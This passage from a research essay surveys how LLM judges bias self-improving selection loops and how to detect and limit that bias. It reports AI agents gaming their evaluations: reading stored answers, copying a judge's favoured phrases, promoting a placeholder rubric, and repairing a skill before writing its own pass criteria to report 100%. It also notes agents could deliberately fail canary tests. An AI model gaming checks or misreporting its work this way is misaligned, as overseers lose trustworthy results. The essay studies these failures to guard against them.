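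A good result is less conclusive, because artificial defects may be easier to spot than real ones. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports such a check on judges that decide whether a rewritten skill still contains each item of the original. When the researchers substituted a skill for a different task, the judges marked only 1.3% and 1.5% of the items as kept. That is a good result, but a skill for the wrong task is easy to recognise. On real rewrites, where the changes are subtler, a second judge agreed with the main one on 87.2% of the labels.

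### A guarantee that needs an unbiased judge

*Ratchet* includes a proof that the library's expected success rate can't fall below the no-skill rate by more than

τ + ε + C·δ

Here τ sets the retirement cut-off (0.10), ε is the allowed error in measuring a skill's contribution after 100 trials (0.20), C is the cap (50), and δ is the chance that one skill's measurement is off by more than ε (0.001). The total is 0.35. The proof assumes that the measured contribution is unbiased, and a lenient judge violates that assumption.

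An accurate grader doesn't satisfy the proof's condition either. The proof defines a skill's contribution as the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, but the curator uses net success, which is the success rate minus the failure rate with the skill. The curator therefore retires a skill that raises success from 26% to 40%, because its net success is −0.20 even though its contribution is +0.14. On easy tasks, it keeps a skill that lowers success from 90% to 60%, because its net success is +0.20 even though its contribution is −0.30.

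The guarantee also offered no protection in the Python experiment, because its lower limit, 35 percentage points below the 26% baseline, was less than zero. The evidence for Ratchet is its measured performance, both in that experiment and on a set of real software repairs, where success rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. The peak overstates the improvement because it comes from picking the best round.

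### When leniency discards useful skills

A curator could avoid the baseline problem by comparing runs with and without the skill. This also changes the effect of the judge's bias. Applying the earlier formula to both success rates and subtracting gives

apparent gain = (1 − α − β) × true gain

The false passes cancel out, but the gain shrinks, so a useful skill can look useless. *Beyond Gain* compares several published retirement rules and proposes another, which retires a skill for a particular model if that model scores at least 0.8 without it. This table shows what a judge with β = 0.3 and α = 0 could do under three of the rules:

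| The curator retires a skill if | True figures | Figures from the judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill is 0.45 or less | 0.30 with the skill | 0.51 | Keeps a failing skill |
| The gain is within 0.10 of zero | 0.42 with the skill, 0.30 without | Gain of 0.08 instead of 0.12 | Discards a helpful skill |
| Success without the skill is at least 0.80 | 0.75 without the skill | 0.83 | Discards a skill too early |

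So the same leniency prevents retirement under one rule and causes it under the others. In *Beyond Gain*, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 99 rubric items near the cut-off. In this regrade, 9% of the judge's decidable full marks had no support. These unsupported marks raised scores near the cut-off by about 0.1.

Rules based on gain have another weakness that even a perfect judge can't fix. A gain of zero may mean that the model no longer needs the skill, or that it fails with or without it. In a set of 844 skills, the gain rule in the table would have retired 57.5% of those for tasks that the model did badly either way. The rule based on success without the skill would have retired none of them, partly because the definition of doing badly uses the same score. When the verdict and the measure of doing badly came from different tasks, the gain rule would have retired 45% and the other rule 14%, but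 these figures come from only 29 decisions.

The practical harm from these mistakes is still unclear. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of agent tasks, deleting the skills that each rule retired had no detectable effect on performance, whereas deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points.

### Why early mistakes last

A bad skill that stays in use keeps producing results, so a better judge may later detect it. But once a judge discards a good skill, that skill produces no new results, and as *Beyond Gain* points out, later use can't correct the mistake.

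Repeated mistakes of this kind also reduce variety. Suppose 25 of a library's 50 skills are good but have a style that the judge dislikes, and each review wrongly discards 20% of those that remain. After ten reviews, fewer than three are left. Replacing the judge at that point would stop the losses, but the new judge could score only the skills still in the library.

The agent may not write the missing skills again. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* had models rewrite skills without feedback for up to 30 rounds. Content was more likely to disappear if it was absent from the skills the model had written on its own. Rewriting caused this loss, not a judge's verdicts, but it suggests that a model is least likely to recreate content that came from outside it.

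Wrongly kept skills also become harder to correct over time. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) reports that accumulated skills first helped agents and then began to mislead them. If an agent has already based new skills on a flawed one, removing the original leaves the flaw in the newer skills.

When a judge accepts duplicates, the size of an archive can overstate its variety. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), an LLM judge decides whether proposed skill programs are new enough to join an archive. Some descriptions listed different preparatory steps that the code didn't faithfully carry out, which may have led the judge to accept duplicates. The judge also has trouble detecting programs that differ in form but do nearly the same thing.

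A curator can reduce the harm by examining more carefully why a skill failed. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) instructs its curator to distinguish a wrong idea from a promising one with a poor implementation or too little test data. A revised skill must then pass new tests. A curator can also retire a skill for one model and keep it for others. In *Beyond Gain*, 19% to 32% of the skills that a rule retired for one model still worked for another.

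Storing retired skills makes mistakes easier to reverse. Ratchet takes these skills out of use but never deletes them, and it restores an earlier copy of the library if the test score stays more than 10 points below its best for five consecutive rounds. With a lenient judge, the score might never fall that far. But Ratchet also stores the output of every attempt, so a developer who finds a better judge could regrade the old outputs and bring back skills it should have kept.

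## How can one tell whether the judge or the candidates changed?

Suppose two-thirds of a loop's candidates are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It then passes 0.9 × 66.7% + 0.3 × 33.3% = 70% of all candidates. A month later the pass rate is 73.3%. The candidates may have improved, so that 72.2% of them are now good, or they may be unchanged and the judge now accepts 40% of the bad ones. Either change would produce the same pass rate, so the developer needs another measurement to tell which one happened.

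### Correcting a pass rate

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the earlier formula for apparent success can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

For the first month this gives (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.30) = 66.7%, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

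The correction fails if the error rates are out of date. If the judge now accepts 40% of bad candidates but the developer still uses 30%, the corrected figure for the second month is (0.733 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 72.2%. The developer would report an improvement of 5.6 points although the candidates had not improved. This error is larger than the 3.3-point error in the raw pass rate because the formula divides by 0.6. With the current rate of 40%, the formula again gives 66.7%.

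*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to adjust a threshold instead of a score. In the example, a developer who requires a true success rate of 80% should set the threshold at a judged pass rate of 78% in the first month and 80% in the second.

A change in the proportion of good candidates does not by itself invalidate the correction. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method, lacks this advantage. It measures the average difference between human labels and judge verdicts on a labelled sample, then adds that difference to the judge's result. If half of the labelled sample is good, the example judge passes 60% of it, so the method subtracts 10 percentage points. This changes the first month's 70% to 60% instead of 66.7%.

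But both kinds of correction can fail if new candidates make mistakes that are harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises against assuming that a judge's error rates measured on one model apply to another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lets the rates differ between groups of outputs. In a selection loop, the candidates change every round, so the developer needs fresh labels on recent ones.

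### How many human labels a judge can save

Those labels also limit the precision of the result. If the developer measures the error rates on 100 good and 100 bad answers, and the judge then marks 1,000 new candidates, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 76% around the corrected 66.7%. The false improvement of 5.6 points would be well within that margin of error. Even if the judge marked an unlimited number of candidates, the interval would extend about 8 points either way, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

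If people instead labelled a random sample of 200 new candidates and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be only 6.5 points either way, so in this example the judge makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers helps only if it gets more than about 85% of each right. The threshold is higher when most answers are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

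A developer can get a more precise estimate by combining the judge's verdicts with the human labels, provided that the labelled answers are a random sample of the current candidates' answers. With unlimited judge calls, the best linear combination is as precise as 1 ÷ (1 − r²) times as many labels used alone, where r is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example, r is 0.62, so combining 200 labels with the verdicts is as precise as using 323 labels alone.

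*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as judge won't beat twice the data*. Under the limit stated in that title, 200 labels plus a judge would be worth at most 400 labels. The limit can't apply to every judge, since one that gets 95% of both good and bad answers right would multiply the value of the labels by about 5 when half the answers are good. The phrase "at the frontier" suggests that the limit concerns models for which no clearly stronger judge exists, which are also the models that developers of self-improving systems most want to evaluate.

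### Rescoring frozen answers

Successive rounds of a loop often differ by only a few points, and a few hundred labels can't measure a difference that small. Checking whether the judge alone has changed is easier, because the developer can give it the same answers again.

Li built a monitor on this principle. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every new output of a product. A strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them, and the monitor combines both sets of scores to watch for a fall in quality. After every fifth output, the strong judge also rescores one answer chosen at random from an anchor set of 200 human-labeled answers. The product can't affect those answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

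The monitor checks for a change after every rescored anchor. An ordinary significance test isn't suitable for this, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Li instead uses a betting test. The monitor starts with a notional stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ·(g − g₀)

where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, g₀ is the average gap when monitoring began, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. A matching bet covers the possibility that the judge has become harsher.

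If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet has no expected profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 to 1%, however often anyone checks. The monitor makes ten bets, one for each direction on each of the five scoring criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

If the judge changes, the stake grows. For example, if the judge becomes more lenient by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, g rises by 0.05. With λ = 1 and no noise, each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.05, so the stake reaches 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 product outputs.

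A quality alarm is ambiguous because scores fall both when the product gets worse and when the judge gets harsher. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm comes first or follows the quality alarm within a set number of outputs (the guard window), and otherwise to the product. If both have changed, the rule is meant to return "judge", because nobody can trust the quality alarm until the judge has been checked.

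Li tested four conditions on HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated assistant answers, with 60 runs per condition. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. Li simulated a change in the judge by lowering its scores by 0.25. The guard window was 50 outputs. The table gives the number of runs with each verdict.

| What changed | Verdict with 200 anchors, one every 5 outputs | Verdict with 50 anchors, one every 20 outputs |
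|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 none, 2 judge | 60 none |
| Product | 41 product, 17 none, 2 judge | 40 product, 20 none |
| Judge | 60 judge | 48 product, 12 judge |
| Both | 60 judge | 50 product, 10 judge |

With too few anchor checks, the monitor usually detected a change but wrongly attributed it to the product, because the quality alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. In a selection loop, a developer who trusted that result might discard good candidates.

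Two more realistic changes were harder to handle. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, most scores rose slightly. The monitor detected this in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries, and never blamed the product. But it had little opportunity to do so, since the quality alarm responds only to falling scores. (Li calls this a silent version bump, though a move from a Pro model to a Flash model is a bigger change than that suggests.)

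A stricter scoring prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowers scores. On HelpSteer2, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the longer window reduced errors from 5 to none. The paper reports this last result as 240 correct runs out of 240, but its table contains only 120.

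Li also compared the betting test with two older methods on the same anchor scores. An ordinary test repeated after every anchor, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs where nothing had changed. A classical change detector, tuned on 60 extra streams to control false alarms, raised one in 8% of such runs, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time.

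The arrangement costs about 64% as much as using the strong judge on everything. It is also slow, with the monitor taking a median of 498 outputs to detect the switch on HelpSteer2. A loop that judges 40 candidates per round would have finished 12 rounds by then, each built on the winners of the one before. However, the loop's developer could rescore the whole anchor set between rounds, as in Zhang and Yang's audit for judge upgrades.

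Li's test follows only the average gap on each criterion, so it could also miss a change like Zhang and Yang's Gemma upgrade, which reordered the proposals but barely moved their average score. A developer who uses scores for selection should therefore compare the order of the anchors as well.

### Choosing the anchors

An anchor is useful only if its score would move when the judge changes. Suppose the pass mark is 7 and the judge becomes one point more lenient. Answers that used to score 2 or 9 get the same verdict as before, but one that scored 6.5 now passes. In a loop with a pass mark, borderline anchors therefore show the change soonest. Best-of-n selection has no pass mark. Its anchors should include groups of similar answers to the same task, because the judge has to choose among such answers.

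The developer needs a random sample of current candidates to estimate the error rates for the correction formula. Borderline anchors would make those rates too high, because the judge makes more mistakes on them than on ordinary candidates. The anchor set also needs some clearly good and clearly bad answers, as in Zhang and Yang's audit.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of anchor, the single fixed opponent that some leaderboards compare every model with to save money. The study tried 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts and checked the resulting rankings against one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. The best and worst models made the poorest anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information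 about how the others ranked. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using the worst anchor instead of the best one lowered the rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking by 0.14.

A weak anchor also increases the number of prompts needed. To show reliably that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an evaluator would need about 1,010 prompts with the most informative anchor and 1,370 with o3. The benchmark has fewer prompts than either number.

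A middling anchor becomes a weak one as the candidates improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that the right anchor depends on the models under comparison, so the original version of a prompt or program becomes a poor anchor once every candidate beats it. Labelled answers also become less useful if they all come from early rounds. Developers can add recent answers from time to time, but they should keep the old ones so that the record remains continuous.

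Detection depends on both the number of anchors and the frequency of checks. Li detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs with 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs. With 150 anchors and a check every 8 outputs, detection rose to 62% on HelpSteer2 and 38% on the summaries. Both settings changed at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Frequency probably explains much of the difference, because the sparse setting allowed only 45 checks after the switch, compared with 180 in the full one. A larger anchor set mainly helps by covering more kinds of answer. Li pooled all topics, so a change that affected only how the judge scored code, for example, would be harder to detect.

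The anchors should be kept away from anything the loop optimises. If a judge's prompt includes them as examples, the judge may reproduce their labels while grading everything else differently. If the generator can read them, it may copy the good ones. Li sets the anchors aside before monitoring begins and never uses them to calibrate the quality alarm. Zhou used a hidden anchor, which is stricter still.

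### When the inputs change

Frozen anchors can't reveal that an unchanged judge is misgrading a new kind of candidate. Kleinkop and colleagues studied this problem with PromptOps, a system that compares a judge's scores with human ratings and rewrites the judge's prompt when necessary. They used shopping chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. Each run had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. PromptOps updated the prompt six times on a fixed schedule. The updates on either side of the change came at turns 163 and 265, so the judge kept its old prompt for about 50 turns after the change.

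The table shows GPT-5.4-nano's median error as a judge, in rating points, when low-rated conversations came first. The last row is calculated from the paper's reported improvements over a judge whose prompt never changed.

| Judge's prompt | Just before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Evolved instructions and selected examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
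| Never updated | 0.8 to 0.9 | about 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | about 0.7 |

The updated prompts lost much of their accuracy, then recovered part of it. The judge that was never updated became more accurate after the change, presumably because the new conversations suited it better. With Gemma 4 as judge, the original prompt's error hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt tuned to recent cases can fail on different ones, not that judges generally get worse when their inputs change. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too specialised, though they did not test this explanation.

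Faster updates lowered PromptOps's overall error from 0.53 on the fixed schedule to 0.47. The faster version updated the rubric whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4. Because errors were often above 0.4, this rule could trigger up to 25 updates instead of six, so some of the benefit may come from the extra updates rather than their timing.

In the initial tests, the best method for Gemma 4 used about 18.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for 500 turns, or about 37,000 per turn. A larger version used 26.3 million without reducing the error. The human labels could cost even more. The experiment immediately supplied 1,500 ratings, three for every turn, whereas a working system would get fewer labels, would get them later, and would see more disagreement among them.

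Each update also creates a new judge, which needs the same checks as any other replacement.

### Putting the checks together

A developer can narrow down why a score changed by rescoring the anchors and collecting human labels on a random sample of current candidates.

| Scores on the anchors | Judge's error rates on current candidates | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The candidates' quality changed |
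| Unchanged | Changed | The candidates changed in a way that the judge handles differently |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge changed, but mainly on answers unlike the current candidates |
| Changed | Changed | The judge changed, and the candidates may have changed too |

In the last case, running the old judge on the new candidates would help separate the two changes, if it is still available. The defect-injection audit can add a quick estimate of the false-pass rate when labels are scarce. "Unchanged" means only that the checks found no difference, and with small samples they can miss a difference of several points.

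### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a time series that raises the same question. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's index of how much internal AI research and development its model Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

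Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. If the same version rated both months, its false-pass rate must have been below 1%, because a judge that wrongly labelled even 2% of other work as led by Claude would have reported about 2% or more in February. The true share in August would then be at least 25%. If a newer model rated the August records, the February figure is not evidence of how often that model errs. With a false-pass rate of 10%, for instance, the true August share would be (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 18%.

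Neither Mint nor Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports whether the rater stayed the same. A changed rater could explain part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, because its false-pass rate would have to go from under 1% to 26%. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% rated above AL3 leaves at least 64% at AL3, where Claude collaborates under close direction. If a new rater rated one in ten of those tasks a level higher, the index would rise by about six points.

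Even a constant rater could make more errors in August if more of the work was close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Anthropic could check for both problems by having the August rater rescore the February records and having people label a sample of borderline tasks from each month. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to internal data as its own employees have, which might let them run these checks independently.

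## Which designs make a selection loop less dependent on its judge?

Developers usually detect a biased or changing judge after the loop has already kept some bad candidates. They can also limit in advance what the judge decides, but they disagree about how much to limit it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that mechanical checks must be able to overrule the judge. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, argue that a judge can direct the whole search if the loop first splits a vague goal into requirements that the judge can check. In both titles, an oracle is a program that measures quality objectively, such as a test suite.

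### Should code overrule the judge?

Wahi spent months running loops that rewrite prompts at work, mostly for reviewing legal and commercial documents. One further loop dealt with rating code. The failures fall into four classes:

| Source of the error | Failures |
|---|---|
| The judge | It praised tidy code that had serious defects, ranked a stray semicolon above an illegal 36-month contract term, failed correct explanations that used different words from the reference, and chose scores before giving reasons |
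| The scoring program | It gave default scores to unreadable replies, crashed on correct answers in a new format, and rejected correct quotations that left out some words |
| The reference labels | An import error reversed some labels, and one test case demanded an answer that no honest analysis could produce |
| Optimisation | Agents read stored answers, a prompt copied the judge's favourite phrases, and a judge tuned on 15 code directories did much worse on all 54 |

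Wahi counts eleven failures, although the catalogue has twelve entries. Five came from the scoring program or the labels, so a perfect judge would not have prevented them.

An early prototype tried to improve a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings initially differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program silently entered a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was closer to the reference than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92 and the selection gate promoted the broken prompt. Counting unreadable replies as failures would have prevented this.

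Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR. One language model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third reviews the draft, but none of them can apply it. Before the review, mechanical checks reject any change that makes too many edits, adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the output format. The reviewer cannot reverse these rejections. When a change passes both stages, PROCTOR applies it, reruns the tests, and undoes it if the pass rate falls.

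In about 50 iterations, Wahi recorded 13 interventions:

- Six changes lowered the pass rate after the reviewer had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three changes told the agent to read files or run commands.
- Two changes added too many examples, though the optimiser's own instructions had allowed them.
- One was the placeholder rubric, and one was a run that passed the impossible test case.

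Wahi writes elsewhere that a gate promoted the placeholder rubric and only a human audit caught it, so the rubric shouldn't count as a success for the gates. The six reversals are better evidence that a reviewer's opinion of a change can't replace testing it.

But the tests themselves often depend on a judge. In the loops with free-form answers, a case passes when a language model judges that the answer meets a written requirement. When one prompt copied phrases the judge favoured, the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. In PROCTOR, code makes the final decision by comparing pass rates, but for free-form answers those rates come from a judge. The code keeps any change that doesn't lower the pass rate, so it would keep that prompt.

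The impossible test case led to a more useful safeguard. Agents with file access found stored results and copied the expected answers, scoring 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without that access. Because no honest agent could pass the impossible case, the perfect score revealed the cheating. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases deliberately. They require almost no extra resources, but an agent could evade them by failing the canary on purpose.

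This is one practitioner's account of private systems, based on one family of models and mostly single runs. Wahi collected failures as they turned up, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each kind is. The paper also does not compare PROCTOR with the same loop without its gates. Its best evidence that the improvements generalise comes from a suite of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, which is only two cases, on the 19 held-out ones.

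The checks add few tokens to the total. In that run, the three language models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, draft and review, and running the tests used about 45 million.

### Splitting a vague goal into requirements

In MADE, a system by Zhao and colleagues, a language model turns a request into a list of yes-or-no requirements, such as "the chart has a title". Another model writes four candidates, and the program discards any that fail to run. GPT-4o then judges whether each candidate meets each requirement and suggests improvements. A candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets, and the higher-scoring half become the parents of the next round.

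The table compares results before and after evolution. On DevAI, evolution lasted at most three rounds, and "before" means the best of the first candidates. On the other benchmarks, "before" means a single answer from an ordinary model.

| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software development) | Requirements met, counting prerequisites | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| DevAI | Tasks solved completely | 3.6% | 1.8% |
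| InfoBench, hard set (complex instructions) | Answers that meet every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen (reasoning and other skills) | Score out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Score out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The two DevAI rows show a weakness of averaging requirements. A program that meets nine of ten requirements scores 90% even if the missing one makes it useless, so selection can favour nearly finished work. The drop in solved tasks could be chance, since the percentages are consistent with a fall from two solved tasks to one out of 55. But the higher share of requirements met did not come with more finished programs.

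On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the judge agent produced the reported scores, so candidates that had merely adapted to the judge would also appear to improve. Zhao and colleagues report no human ratings for any benchmark. They showed that the judge gave similar scores when they repeated its calls or added noise to the charts, but this doesn't rule out bias. The results show that splitting a goal into requirements gives a loop something definite to optimise, but they don't establish that people would prefer the winning candidates.

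When the creator received only the scores, without the suggestions, the MatPlotBench result fell from 59.9 to 54.3. Evolution raised the average cost of a chart from $0.006 to $0.104.

The two positions overlap, since MADE uses a mechanical check to discard candidates that don't run, and Wahi keeps language models for questions that code can't answer. A sensible combination is to split the goal into requirements, use code to test every requirement it can, and leave only the rest to the judge. Suppose a judge passes 30% of failures, and code can detect two-thirds of all failures. If the judge does equally well on the remaining third, only 10% of all failures get through. A human still needs to check the list of requirements, because neither the code nor the judge will test a requirement that the list omits.

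### Keeping the proposer, judge and approver apart

An agent that both runs and grades a test can hide a fault by repairing it. *AEVAL* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at NVIDIA in which an agent tested a skill that a developer had changed. The first run failed because a configuration entry was missing. The agent edited the skill, ran it again, and wrote its own pass criteria after seeing the output. It reported a 100% pass rate, even though the skill had worked only after the agent's edit.

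AEVAL prevents this in three ways. An agent writes the pass criteria before anything runs, a separate grader sees only the outputs and a record of the run, and a criterion counts as failed if the skill met it only because of a repair. The researchers tested this on an image-segmentation skill with deliberately wrong command names. Ordinary grading gave the skill 100%. AEVAL recorded three errors on the first attempt and two repairs, and it failed the skill on the criterion that the command names should work unmodified.

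Separation removes the opportunity to hide repairs, but it doesn't make the grader accurate or consistent. In matched tests, Anand and colleagues used a Claude-family agent and a GPT-family agent to evaluate the same skill. The agents found similar problems but disagreed about their severity. On average, the Claude-family agent marked 41% of its suggested fixes as serious enough to block the change, and the GPT-family agent marked 82%. The figures are uncertain because each agent had only three runs. Still, a loop that used these ratings to block changes could accept or reject the same change depending on which agent graded it.

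The evidence for AEVAL consists mostly of a few cases, and the researchers leave a full quantitative study for later. Each matched run took 29 to 67 minutes, and the system could reuse most input tokens from a cache at a lower price.

Separate roles can also influence each other over time. In PROCTOR, a drafter whose change fails review gets up to three attempts and remembers the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that reviewer.

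### Learning stricter criteria from labelled failures

A developer could instead try to make the judge harder to fool. Wahi spent four rounds tightening the code judge's rubric, but exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above its starting value of 46.3%. Agreement reached 51.9% when Wahi then required the judge to write its reasons before its score. That is 5.6 points higher than the original judge, or three more directories out of 54. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 points, measured from the previous round, which had the lowest agreement. A model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories.

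*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method that uses a judge's mistakes to revise its rubric. The judge starts with a general rubric and assesses agent runs with known outcomes. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, along with the correct results, and rewrites the rubric. RubricForge keeps the version whose judgments best match the labels in a separate set, then freezes it.

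The main test used customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database to decide whether the agent succeeded. In one failed run, the booking tool reported that the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The judge accepted the agent's claim under the general rubric but rejected the run under the new one.

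| Rubric | Failures passed, of 52 | Successes rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General | 9 | 8 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 8 |

This is a one-third reduction in false passes, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The difference is three runs and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.248). On WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

They argue that false passes matter most because a false fail only leads to a retry. This is less true in a loop that discards what it rejects. With either rubric, the judge rejected 80% of successful runs, so a loop that relied on it would discard most of its good candidates. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might benefit more. The method needed 111 labelled runs for τ-bench and about 200 judging calls, after which each verdict took a single call.

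### Abstaining and asking someone else

A judge does not have to decide every case. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) lets a developer set a target for how often the judge should agree with people, and the judge abstains when its confidence is too low to meet that target.

The method first needs a good measure of confidence. To get one, it prompts the judge up to five times, each time with a few example choices from a different human rater, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the simulated raters disagree, confidence is low. Asking a model how sure it is works poorly, because models tend to overestimate their agreement with people.

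The developer then sets a threshold using comparisons that people have already labelled. A program starts with a very strict threshold, lowers it step by step and calculates an upper bound on the disagreement rate at each step. It stops before the bound exceeds the limit. In use, a cheap judge decides the cases that meet its threshold and passes the others to a stronger judge. If a case doesn't meet the strongest judge's threshold either, the system abstains.

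In tests on summaries of online posts, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the judges, a higher target left more cases undecided:

| Target agreement with people | Agreement achieved | Share of cases decided |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 96.0% |
| 80% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 95.6% | 28.9% |

At the 90% target, the system met its goal in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The two cheaper models made more than half of the decisions, so escalation can also save money.

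The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and a selection loop gradually breaks this assumption. Candidates may become so similar that the judge abstains more often, which requires more human time but does little harm. Candidates that have learned to look convincing are more dangerous, because the judge may misjudge them with high confidence and never escalate them. Fresh labels on recent candidates would let the developer recalibrate the thresholds. The guarantee also covers average agreement with humans across all the cases the judge decides, so agreement could be lower on the close comparisons that matter most late in a loop.

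### Weak judges as a measure of confidence

Zhou's experiments showed that a majority vote offers little protection once candidates have learned to exploit mistakes the judges share. A panel can still help estimate how uncertain a verdict is. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Yanran Li (2026) argues that developers with labelled data shouldn't discard judges merely because they are inaccurate.

Suppose three judges make independent mistakes and choose the better of two answers 80%, 70% and 30% of the time. The third is usually wrong, so its vote for B is evidence for A. If the first two choose A and the third chooses B, the odds in favour of A are

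(0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 21.8

which is a probability of about 96%. If all three choose A, the last factor becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.7, the odds fall to 4 and the probability is 80%. A majority vote would treat the unanimous verdict as the stronger one.

Li tested this idea on four benchmarks with between 38 and 174 judges, many of them reward models. He used half of each benchmark's labels to estimate the judges' reliability and correct the combined probabilities, and the other half for testing. Keeping only the five most accurate judges raised the log-loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, by 19% to 123%. These increases are small in absolute terms. The largest was from 0.006 to 0.013, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability given to the correct answer from 99.4% to 98.7%. Without the correction step, removing weak judges could improve accuracy.

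A loop could use these probabilities to decide which cases a person should review. But the benchmarks were fixed, and if candidates change so that a formerly unreliable judge becomes right about them, reversing its vote will add errors. A large panel also multiplies the number of calls, so the method makes most sense for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a new version.

### Testing whether the judge can do the task

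All of these designs assume that the judge can tell good work from bad. *Competence, Not Accuracy* proposes a way to test this before the judge controls a loop. It treats a reference-free judge as a solver that works out its own answer and accepts a candidate only if it matches that answer.

Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge solves it with probability c. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong one only if it happens to make the same mistake, which has a probability of (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1) if its errors are spread evenly. The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

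AUC = ½ · (1 + c − (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1))

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the formula exceeds 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k. If questions have five options, the judge must therefore solve more than 20% of them itself. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge that shares the candidate's mistakes will accept them.

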